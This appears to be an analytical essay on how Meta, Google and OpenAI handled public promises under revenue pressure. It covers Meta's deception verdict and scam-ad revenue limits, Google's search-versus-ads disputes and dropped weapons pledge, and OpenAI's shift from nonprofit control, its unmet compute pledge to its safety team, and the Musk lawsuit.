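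The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds* reports that Meta's lawyers accused the state of cherry-picking snippets from statements in which the company also admitted its handling of privacy and misinformation was imperfect. They also called the evidence outdated and said New Mexico had found only one other data breach in five years, according to ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026). The argument about context is a partial defense of broad claims such as "you have control", but it does little to explain why Facebook promised notices and then sent so few.

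The judge also found that Facebook kept making promises after its employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. If that finding survives appeal, it rules out an honest mistake. It doesn't prove that growth was the reason in every case, since a company may also mislead people to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. The jury did not have to choose between these motives.

### From 26 statements to $25 billion

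New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. The jury counted one violation for every person in a statement's potential audience. For statements in major news outlets it used roughly the state's whole population, and for those on Facebook's own channels an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020. Hendrix gives the figures from the verdict form:

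| Where the statement appeared | Misleading statements | People counted for each | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major news outlets | 11 | 2,100,000 | 23,100,000 |
| Company channels, including earnings calls | 15 | 1,386,648 | 20,799,720 |
| Total | 26 | | 43,899,720 |

At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would come to about $219.5 billion. On 21 October Mathew ruled that the law would justify that sum, citing factors including the length of the deception and senior leaders' part in it. He then cut the penalty to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta for no more than $3.45 billion.

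The maximum penalty depends heavily on how violations are counted. Nine of the misleading statements concerned Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica, and Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, attributes more than 18.1 million violations to them. Each statement that appeared in the news was counted once for every resident, including infants, so the total implies that eight of the nine had appeared there. A Facebook user in New Mexico was counted as deceived 26 times. If the jury had counted each user only once, the maximum penalty would have been $6.9 billion.

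Meta has made this its main objection. Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports that Meta's lawyer, Matthew Nicholson, told the judge the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw or heard the statements, or was harmed by them. New Mexico's law covers statements that may deceive, so the state could prove deception without identifying anyone who was deceived. It is less clear whether the state can then count a violation for everyone who might have seen or heard the statements. In CNA's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, the law professor Peter Ormerod calls this the judgment's most vulnerable point. Eric Goldman, another law professor, suspects that violations were counted more than once. A third, Daryl Lim, replies that size alone won't overturn a penalty when the statute allows one for each willful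 violation.

C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, also called the suit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and said that Meta would win on appeal. The free-speech argument is stronger for the content rules than for factual claims about users' data, because courts protect a platform's freedom to choose what it publishes, while American law gives little protection to misleading commercial statements. An appeal could take three or four years. A higher court may reduce the number of violations or the payment for each but uphold the finding that Facebook misled people, which matters more than the total penalty for judging its promises.

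The penalty equals about one-eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue, or five months of its net profit that year, which was about $60 billion. Interest of 15 percent a year adds $3.75 billion for each year Meta delays payment. The penalty is about 54 times the $459 million for which nearly all the other states had released their Cambridge Analytica claims two months earlier. The same conduct cannot have harmed New Mexicans that much more than everyone else, so neither amount is a good measure of the damage. New Mexico risked a trial, under a law that let it count each statement once for every person in its audience.

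Meta's shares rose about 2 percent after the announcement. They were up around 4 percent in after-hours trading, but by then the company had also reported better sales than analysts expected. The first rise may mean investors had feared a larger penalty or expect the courts to reduce this one. The total penalty is 1.4 percent of Meta's $1.8 trillion market value, less than the shares can move on an ordinary day. The state had argued that Meta would change only if a penalty affected its stock price, and this one did not lower the price, at least on the first day.

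### The scam-advertising documents

Meta forbids fraudulent ads and says that neither it nor its users want them. This is a stated value, since Meta has not promised to keep fraud below any particular level. In November 2025 Horwitz, by then at Reuters, published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. According to internal documents he obtained, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. These ads included some for illegal gambling and prohibited medical products, so not all of the $16 billion was from fraud. Meta separately estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" ads, which showed clear signs of being scams.

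Horwitz also reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud. Some threshold is necessary, because software makes mistakes and a wrongly banned shop may lose its main source of customers. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, F the harm from leaving a fraud in place and H the harm from banning an honest business. Banning does less expected harm than waiting when

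p × F > (1 − p) × H.

A threshold of 0.95 for banning advertisers is right only if one wrongful ban is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business, since 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. That weighting might be defensible if a ban were permanent and the suspected fraud trivial. It is much harder to defend for fake investment schemes that can take a victim's savings, especially when Meta could suspend an advertiser while checking its identity.

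Meta charged suspicious advertisers below the threshold more for ads. It says the higher price makes them less likely to win auctions for advertising space, which reduces the number of scams people see. The policy may well do that, but when a suspected scammer wins anyway, Meta earns more from that ad than it would from an honest one.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue. A manager reminded colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails." In the first half of that year, the limit came to about $135 million out of $90 billion. Meta expected about $3.5 billion from the higher-risk scam ads over a similar period, so the team could have removed less than 4 percent of that income before reaching the limit.

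The revenue limit is more direct evidence that growth incentives overrode Meta's stated values than the number of scam ads, because managers had to decide in advance what to do when enforcement and income conflicted. They knew that the team might find fraud it could remove, and they told it when to stop. A large number of scam ads would not by itself prove an override, since fraudsters adapt quickly and even a company that tried its hardest would miss many of them. The limit was based on lost revenue from honest and dishonest advertisers alike, so it was poorly suited to the innocent purpose such a limit can have, which is to catch a faulty filter before it bans thousands of honest businesses. A limit for that purpose would be based on the number of advertisers wrongly banned.

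Other passages in the documents resemble the calculation of a firm that weighs only money. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, and staff noted that income from the riskiest ones almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. In the condition for keeping a promise, G was about $7 billion a year and L at most $1 billion, before any discount for the chance of escaping punishment. That comparison leaves out R, the users and advertisers whom fraud drives away. Meta did plan to lower the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods, from about 10 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025 and 6 percent a year later.

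Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view of the company's work against fraud. He called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he did not give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. If the numbers are right, those are real efforts, though the number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is and whether users think it worthwhile. Publishing the February document in full would help settle whether the limit was binding.

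Documents reported by Reuters in December 2025 allow a rough comparison of Meta's advertising revenue from China before and after it acted against banned ads. In 2024, ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content brought in about 19 percent of Meta's $18 billion in Chinese advertising revenue. A dedicated team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of that year. Managers then told the team to pause its work after what was described in one document as an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", and by mid-2025 the share was back at 16 percent. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Even if he is right about the instruction, Meta had found a way to halve the share of revenue from banned ads and then let it rise most of the way back.

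## Google: search quality, advertising and the pledge on weapons

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described the conflict between advertisers and users before they sold any advertising. In 1998, as graduate students at Stanford, they presented their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, *Advertising and Mixed Motives*, they warned that the goals of advertising "do not always correspond to providing quality search to users". One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to them.

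Six years later Google itself depended on advertising revenue. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, which accompanied the 2004 share sale, Page called serving users the company's "number one priority" and explained "Don't be evil" as a willingness to give up some short-term gains. Beyond these stated values, he made a commitment that outsiders could at least partly check, that Google would label ads clearly and would not accept payment for search results or for inclusion in them. He criticised companies that strain to "make their quarter", and said Google would decline to give investors earnings forecasts. To protect this independence, the founders kept shares with ten votes each. The *2005 Founders' Letter* called "Don't be evil" the company's "moral compass".

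Google's promise about inclusion lasted eight years for product search. In May 2012 the company announced that this service would list only items whose sellers paid. It said that paying merchants would keep their prices and stock information up to date, and it labelled the listings as sponsored. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered the search industry and later joined Google, pointed out that the company had once called this practice evil. Google replied that the listings were now ads, which it had always sold. The labels support this defense, but Google had still replaced a free service that covered every shop with one that covered only advertisers.

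### The 2019 emails

Each Google search counts as a query and produces a results page where Google can show ads, so its advertising business needs more queries to grow. But the number of queries is a poor measure of how well search works, because someone looking up a train time may make three queries if the first answer is useless and only one if it is right.

In emails from early 2019, which the Justice Department used as evidence in its monopoly case, Google's managers argued about this. Finance staff had asked the search team for two million more daily desktop users in the United States and one million in Germany. Shashi Thakur, a search executive, refused to promise a precise number and wrote, "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads." He compared search to a shopping mall, where visitors who quickly find what they want look at fewer products that day but come back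 more often. His colleague Nick Fox explained the ads team's complaint by comparing Google to a factory, with the ads team responsible for the price of its goods and the search team for the quantity. The ads team thought the search team was doing too little to increase quantity. Fox preferred the search team's approach. He noted that the ads team's approach had produced two and a half screens of ads on phones, along with strong revenue growth.

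On 5 February the advertising executive Jerry Dischler and a colleague declared a "code yellow", Google's name for an internal emergency, because search revenue was falling behind plan. Darin Fisher, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, forwarded the notice to Ben Gomes, the head of search. Dischler asked search and Chrome each to appoint someone to find out why queries were growing too slowly. The emergency would end once revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and planned launches were on track. He also asked recipients not to share the message, since Google prided itself on not making its teams worry about revenue.

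Gomes had already told colleagues in November 2018 that growth was a proper goal but benefit to users had to come first. The day after the notice, he wrote that search was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate lost queries but not lost revenue, and worried that "growth is all we are thinking about". He added that he could be persuaded either way. The emergency lasted seven weeks, during which Google reassigned search and Chrome engineers to the problem, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

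In late March Gomes drafted a longer objection to using queries as the measure of growth. Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’* describes his point that Google could easily raise the number in ways that hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction. He never sent the draft to Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran advertising, but Gizmodo reports that the two agreed to count groups of queries instead. This was a concession to the search team, because a count of groups should rise less when someone has to repeat a failed search.

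As the pressure continued, Google modified the old separation between search and ads. In the *2019 Commercial OKR*, an April 2019 slide deck on company targets (OKRs), managers wrote that revenue should be "a motivator, not a decider" and that ranking must stay separate from ads. They also planned for the search and ads teams to develop new features together from the start, so that advertising could follow sooner. Their example was job listings, where Google saw room for a new kind of paid listing.

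### A change that everyone agreed was worse for users

The clearest conflict concerned Chrome. Seven months earlier, Google had changed the suggestions in Chrome's address bar, and people then made fewer searches. The ads team had approved the change but now wanted the lost queries back, and one option was to reverse it. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, wrote on 30 April that everyone agreed the reversal would be worse for users. Google had tested the reversal on a group of users, and some of them had reported it on Reddit as a bug.

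Sabharwal offered other ways to increase the number of queries, including two new kinds of search suggestion that he began releasing the next day and believed were good for users. Dischler replied on 3 May that this would not be enough, and that sales staff would miss their quota for a second quarter and the share price would suffer. He wrote that he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and did not want to poison any team's culture. But he asked his colleagues to reconsider the reversal, writing, "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" Page had promised in 2004 to resist this kind of pressure.

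The emails end before the executives reached a decision, so they prove only that, for the sake of one quarter's revenue, managers seriously considered a change they knew would make the product worse. In the same email, Dischler mentioned a new mobile layout that the search and ads teams were hurrying to finish by the end of May and that would be "very revenue positive". On 22 May, Google introduced a redesigned mobile results page, which replaced the green label on ads with a black one, placed where an ordinary result had its site's icon. Dischler did not describe the layout, but the timing fits this redesign. If they were the same, the promise of clear labels was also under pressure from revenue goals.

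In 2024, the technology writer Ed Zitron argued that Raghavan and the ads team had ruined search. Google told Search Engine Roundtable that its ads systems do not affect unpaid results, and dismissed as "baseless speculation" Zitron's claim that a March 2019 update had undone earlier improvements. It also pointed to testimony from the trial, where Dischler had said that the ranking team uses no data from the ads team. Gomes had said that Google would never turn off spelling correction and could not directly increase queries without making search better.

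That last remark is hard to reconcile with the April slides, in which managers noted that it was easy to increase queries temporarily in ways that hurt users. However, nobody has produced an email showing that the ads team altered a result's ranking. Zitron replied in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that the ads and finance divisions influence search even if their software does not (*In Response To Google*). Both claims can be true, because a company can exclude revenue from its ranking formula while letting revenue targets determine what its engineers build, how the page looks and how many ads appear above the first result.

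In June 2020 Raghavan took charge of search as well as ads, and Gomes moved to education products. Critics see this as when the ads side won. But the disputed events all took place while Gomes still ran search, so the change of leadership may have been as much a result of the pressure as a cause of it.

### What the court found

On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads beside search results. He relied partly on an internal Google study from 2020. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* summarises the finding that Google could lower search quality without losing revenue and changed its product without worrying that users would leave.

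In the condition for keeping a promise, R (the business a firm loses by letting people down) was therefore close to zero. Google spent heavily to keep R low, paying Apple, Samsung and others $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default search engine. AdExchanger reports that Sridhar Ramaswamy, who once ran Google's ads business and later founded a rival search engine, testified that such payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place".

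Mehta did not find that Google had used this power to make search worse, and he called its search engine the best in the industry. Google stresses the same point in *Key takeaways from the Search trial*, adding that in 2018 its search engineering team was five times the size of the team for Microsoft's Bing. If Google could have cut those costs without losing revenue and didn't, that counts in its favor more than a good product would in a market where users could easily leave. But it may also have been spending to stay ahead of rivals it expected later.

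Outside evidence on search quality is mixed. In the 2024 paper *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results for 7,392 product-review searches over a year. They found many low-quality pages written to earn commissions, but Bing and DuckDuckGo had the same problem, and Google's results improved somewhat during the study. Web spam therefore explains part of the decline that users complain about.

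According to the ruling, advertisers fared worse than users. The Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quotes the opinion's findings that Google profitably raised ad prices "substantially above the competitive level" and made its text ads worse. Google also gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their ads and stopped letting them opt out of loose keyword matching. Dischler had testified that Google sometimes raised prices by 5 percent to meet revenue targets. The founders had promised advertisers much less than they promised users, so this conduct broke no central pledge, but it shows what Google did to meet its targets where it had market power and had made few promises.

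Mehta ruled on remedies in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) filed on 2 September. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He barred exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but the final judgment limits these contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government cross-appealed in February, which put the case before the federal appeals court in Washington. The remedies do not separate search from ads inside the company, but if they help rivals, users will find it easier to leave and R will rise.

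### The ban on weapons

Google's pledge on weapons began as a concession to its staff. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. When employees learned of it in 2018, more than 4,000 told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a signed letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse the following March.

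Google had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, but internal emails obtained by The Intercept suggested that executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been less than 0.2 percent of the company's 2018 revenue. Losing AI researchers to competitors could have cost it far more, so a firm that weighed only money might well have made the same choice.

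Days later Pichai published the AI Principles, which listed uses for which Google would not design or deploy AI. These included weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The wording was open to interpretation, since software that finds vehicles in a video isn't obviously a weapon, but developing targeting software would clearly have broken the commitment.

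In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also admitted that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. Google gradually returned to defence work. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, which Google maintained did not cover weapons or intelligence work. In December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after employees held sit-ins against the Israeli contract.

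On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of prohibited uses. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post that did not mention weapons. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This replaced a commitment with a stated value, since it is hard to say which weapons would breach the new wording.

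In July 2025, after Google dropped the ban, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. In December it chose a version of Google's Gemini as the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for about three million military and civilian staff. Much of the work there is office work, such as summarising documents, which the 2018 list would have allowed, so these deals alone do not show that Google needed to drop the ban. They do reflect a closer relationship with a customer that disliked such limits.

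### Leaving China, and nearly going back

Google had once given up more than a contract, when it stopped censoring its search engine in China. It had run the censored version since 2006, arguing that partial access to information was better than none. In January 2010 it disclosed a cyberattack from China that had partly targeted the email accounts of human rights activists, and said it would no longer censor results. In March it redirected Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

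Analysts put Google's Chinese revenue at roughly $300 million to $600 million a year, at most about 2.5 percent of its total. The larger loss was future growth. Google had around a third of the search market in a country with 384 million internet users, a number that later passed a billion. It lost most of that share, and the authorities eventually blocked its main services. The attack also gave Google a security reason to leave, but the company could have improved its defenses and stayed, as other foreign companies did. Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, pushed for the decision, and Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, reportedly argued against it. The founders' voting shares prevented investors from overruling them.

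By 2017 Google was working on a return to China with Dragonfly, a search app that would have blocked sites and searches on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018, two months after Pichai had published principles that ruled out AI contrary to human rights. About 1,400 employees signed a protest letter. Pichai defended Dragonfly as an experiment and said it could answer more than 99 percent of queries, but that figure gives little information about the queries it would have blocked. In July 2019 a Google executive told the Senate that the company had ended the project. Google never launched the app, so it kept to its 2010 decision, but only after employees and the press had intervened.

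### Why the promises changed

Google prepared to reverse the China decision after about seven years and dropped the weapons ban after less than seven. Google made each promise when the immediate loss was small and reconsidered it when the business it was giving up had grown. Two cases are too few to show how long such promises usually last.

A change of leadership partly explains Dragonfly, since Brin and Page had handed daily control of Google to Pichai in 2015, before the project began. It is a poor explanation for the reversal on weapons, because Pichai was chief executive both when Google adopted the ban and when it removed it. Hassabis had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, and seven years later he co-wrote the post that replaced the ban. Brin and Page held a majority of the votes throughout, which gave them the power to resist investors,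 but such power protects a promise only while the people who hold it want to keep that promise.

Politics fits the timing better, as Donald Trump had returned to office two weeks before the ban ended. But OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies the day before he was elected that November. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also changed many people's views of defence work. Hassabis and Manyika may have sincerely believed that democracies needed Google's help, but their argument would have justified only a narrower change. Google could have allowed defence work for democratic governments while refusing to build weapons that choose targets without human approval. It could also have kept the surveillance clause, since a democracy can defend itself without violating international norms on surveillance.

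Competition is the best single explanation for Google dropping its pledge on weapons, because its main rivals had already accepted military customers. The fear of losing customers to rivals is itself a growth incentive. Employees' leverage against that incentive had weakened. In 2018 Google gave in to employees it needed to keep. By 2025 it had laid off 12,000 people and dismissed protesters, and employees who objected to military work had fewer rivals to join that refused it.

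No outsider could enforce the list of banned uses, so L in the condition was close to zero and the promise depended on R. The older promise not to sell places in ordinary search results has stronger legal backing. The Federal Trade Commission told search companies in 2002, and again in 2013, that failing to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones could be illegal deception. Google can put more ads on the page and make their labels less prominent, but secretly selling the top unpaid result would risk legal action as well as damage to its reputation.

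## OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a company with shareholders

Google's founders protected their promises with voting shares. OpenAI began with a stronger protection, because it had no shareholders. In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others announced a nonprofit laboratory that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Incorporating as a nonprofit gave this stated value legal force, because a charity may not hand its assets to private owners. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

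In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The promise is unusually specific, but OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned and how close they are to AGI. Making the promise required no sacrifice in 2018, but keeping it could mean giving up most of the business.

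### The cap on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times what they put in and expected lower caps in later rounds. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

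If an investor puts in I and the stake eventually returns V, then

investor's share = the smaller of V and 100 × I,

nonprofit's share = whatever remains of V.

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which must return $1 billion before the cap applies. If it returns $200 million, the investor keeps all of it. If it returns $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $2 billion. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which its founders thought possible.

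The cap was also supposed to make OpenAI safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI said it had limited returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

Later investors negotiated their own caps. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, outside the first round. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license technology to pay for its mission but would refuse any license that conflicted with it. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, records Altman saying in 2021 that the cap had come down to single digits. But in 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would let the 100-fold cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI made the change before any investor had reached the cap. At 20 percent a year, the cap would double within four years and exceed 1,000-fold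 in the thirteenth.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over four years. Chips were scarce and every team wanted more of them, so keeping this promise, unlike the one in the Charter, meant leaving less computing power for other teams from the start.

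The promise would also have become easier to keep as OpenAI's computing power grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and later expanded to 1,000, the promised 20 units would have fallen from 20 percent of the total to 2 percent.

In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. He cited about half a dozen people familiar with its work. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups, less than a year into the planned four years.

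Strictly, OpenAI had until mid-2027 to meet this commitment, and the announcement did not specify how much was due each year. The company could also have counted alignment research elsewhere towards the total, but it published no figures. Leike's account calls for some caution because he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Still, he knew how much computing power his team had, and several other insiders agreed with him. OpenAI probably broke the commitment. The evidence that it did so for growth is weaker, consisting mostly of Leike's remark about products.

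### The plan to end nonprofit control

The nonprofit's board had used its power over the company to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to take that power away. A new for-profit company would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors had a direct interest in the change. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, on terms that allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

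OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that the 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Earlier versions included the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the loss of "safely" with the move to a for-profit company. The timing suggests a connection, but a summary on a tax form doesn't define a charity's legal purpose. The Delaware attorney general's office still describes the mission as including safe development.

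Opponents of the plan argued that the nonprofit was giving up valuable control of the company. Buyers normally pay extra for control, and Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen put that premium at $30 billion or more (The Markup, 2025). Former employees and charities asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene. OpenAI accused one group of petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), but it had already announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes that change to pressure from the two attorneys general.

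### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law doesn't say how much weight each deserves, so directors may put the public benefit first, but they are rarely forced to. Courts will generally accept an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need to own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

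The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The profit caps ended. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That would require average growth of about 17 percent a year. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

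The attorneys general agreed not to object on certain conditions. The most important, from Delaware's announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
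- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission.

The first condition goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law, under which directors weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. It replaces that weighing with a rule, but only for decisions about safety and security. Directors can still weigh the two when deciding on lobbying, or on advertising in ChatGPT where no safety issue arises.

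Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers who had campaigned against the original plan, calls the result substantially better than that plan but worse than the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the company. It also identifies weaknesses in the foundation's control. All but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people ran the company and supervised it. California required only one more director to serve the foundation alone, and gave it a year to comply. Two-thirds of the shareholders can also remove the company's directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

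Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is an exception, but its failure supports his larger point. OpenAI's actions when safety costs it money, as in its pauses of 2026, are better evidence of whether the committee will use its veto than the legal text is.

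The Charter's place in the new structure is uncertain. Delaware's conditions have the company use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, and California's require it to publish the Charter. But the certificate of incorporation does not include the promise to stop competing and assist another project, and according to Not For Private Gain, the promise cannot bind the company unless it does. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles without that promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the promise in June. This inconsistency gives rivals and regulators little reason to rely on it.

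### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted $150 billion in damages, and he wanted Altman removed and the 2025 restructuring reversed, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The trial ran in Oakland from 27 April to 18 May 2026.

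The most damaging documents on money and mission came from Brockman's private journal, which the court had unsealed in January. In the autumn of 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk over a possible for-profit company, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and then set up a benefit corporation three months later, "it was a lie". The first entry shows that he was thinking about his own fortune, but not that this determined any decision. The second matters more because it shows that a founder understood what an assurance about the nonprofit would mean to the person funding it.

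OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the journal selectively and had himself agreed in 2017 that a for-profit company was the next step. His later conduct supports the second point. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that in early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla, and that the other founders refused. OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that no binding agreement required it to remain purely a nonprofit and that advanced AI needed far more money than donors could give, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. Musk also runs a competing AI developer. All this weakens his claim that OpenAI deceived him, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI owed the public.

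The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. The nine jurors, who were only advising Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, and she adopted their finding. He had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, so any harm had to fall after August 2021 for the first and August 2022 for the second. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that the verdict form required the jurors to stop once they had answered yes on timing. They therefore never considered the alleged breach.

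Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Because other claims in the case remained open, he first needed either the whole case to end or a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for the separate judgment on 19 May. Mondaq reports that, as of August 2026, the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Some headlines about a Ninth Circuit appeal concern a different lawsuit, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The claims still open in Musk's case are mainly about competition, and the judge has appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case.

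The outcome shows how a sanction can lapse. L counts in the condition for keeping a promise only if someone entitled to sue does so in time. After the donor's deadline passed, the attorneys general were the main people left who could enforce the original charitable purpose, and they had chosen to negotiate.

### Did OpenAI drop each limit when it began to bind?

OpenAI has a strong argument that it needed more capital than donations could provide. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reports that the company has raised more than $185 billion since 2015 and will reportedly burn through over $100 billion more by 2029. Its donations had totaled about $130 million. Even the Gates Foundation, with an endowment of around $77 billion, could not have covered OpenAI's costs. Musk himself told the founders in December 2018 that OpenAI needed billions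 of dollars a year.

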